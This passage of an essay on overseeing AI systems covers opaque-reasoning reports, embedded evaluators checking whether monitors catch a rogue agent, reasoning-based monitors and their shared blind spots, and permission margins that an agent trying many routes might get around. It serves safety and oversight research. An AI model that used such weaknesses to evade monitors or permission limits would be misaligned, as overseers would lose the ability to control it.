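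Contracts can, however, cover the conditions that make a model easy to oversee. Redwood Research proposes regular reports on "opaque serial depth", which is roughly how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing anything readable. The reports would cover unreleased models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, and outside evaluators would verify the reports. Redwood suggests the evaluators might not need to see the designs, because interviews with employees and a way for employees to report false claims could be enough. The reports would resemble a leakage contract, because they would disclose how much reasoning a model can do out of sight but not how the model is implemented.

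Selective access is better suited to questions about motives. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call for independent evaluators to work inside a developer and test specific claims, such as the claim that its monitors would detect a rogue agent. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot. Such evaluators can learn far more than outside testers, but they depend on the developer for access, and the public has to trust their judgment on evidence it can't see.

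Few organisations need everyone to understand every layer. Architect Elevator recommends keeping a few people who know the lower layers, and relying on the vendor's experts where customers have no access. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) gives a reason based on Tesler's law, a principle from interface design. A system has some complexity that nobody can remove, so making it simpler for users means that somebody else has to deal with it. With a language model, most of that work falls to the developer's staff, and a hospital or bank that buys the service can't solve the problem by hiring its own experts.

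AI tools can read far more than specialists can. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to an agent's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions. Giving a weak monitor more computing time also helped it watch a stronger agent, especially when it could read the agent's reasoning. But the monitor is also a trained system, with only weak guarantees about how it will behave. If it comes from the same developer as the agent, the two may share blind spots. Adding a second monitor of a different design, or having people review a random sample, reduces that risk.

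Safety margins require the least understanding. Digital circuits tolerate almost a volt of interference without anyone needing to identify its source. For an AI agent, a margin might mean withholding permissions it seldom needs, or requiring a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes another margin, in which developers use a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a large one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability while being easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power to run.

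Margins are reliable against random disturbances but weaker against anything that searches for a way around them. Browser makers made clocks coarser to block timing attacks, but attackers repeated their measurements until the small differences added up. An AI agent that tries many routes to its goal may similarly find one that its permissions failed to cover. Margins therefore work best when they limit the damage an agent can do, whatever route it takes.

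### Relying on layers that people don't understand

People already rely on layers they don't understand, from transistors to numerical libraries. This is reasonable because specialists understand those layers, and a contract states what users need to know about them.

Nobody has that kind of understanding of a large model's weights, so users have to rely on its record in checked work and on limits to the harm it can do. That may be enough for a model that drafts code with thorough tests, since the tests will catch most mistakes and someone can undo them. It is much weaker support for giving an agent control of a power grid, where the failures that matter are rare, so a good record provides little evidence about them.

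Overseers also need a minimum understanding of the task itself. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* that oversight tends to collapse at a threshold instead of declining gradually. In normal conditions, the AI system makes up for whatever its users have forgotten, so they appear competent. When something unusual happens, they can't work out which assumption failed. A doctor, for example, would need to recognise a contradiction in a diagnosis and know when to call for help, but wouldn't need to be able to do everything without AI. The threshold is a hypothesis in a position paper, but gradual decline would also be a problem.

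The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* adds that people keep such knowledge through practice, and that they lose this practice when they hand the work to AI. In flight-simulator studies it cites, pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, even though they had the information to catch the mistake. The article recommends that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots fly without autopilot. This would help a radiologist notice a wrong diagnosis but not find out why the model made it, so the hospital would still need somebody with access to the layers below.
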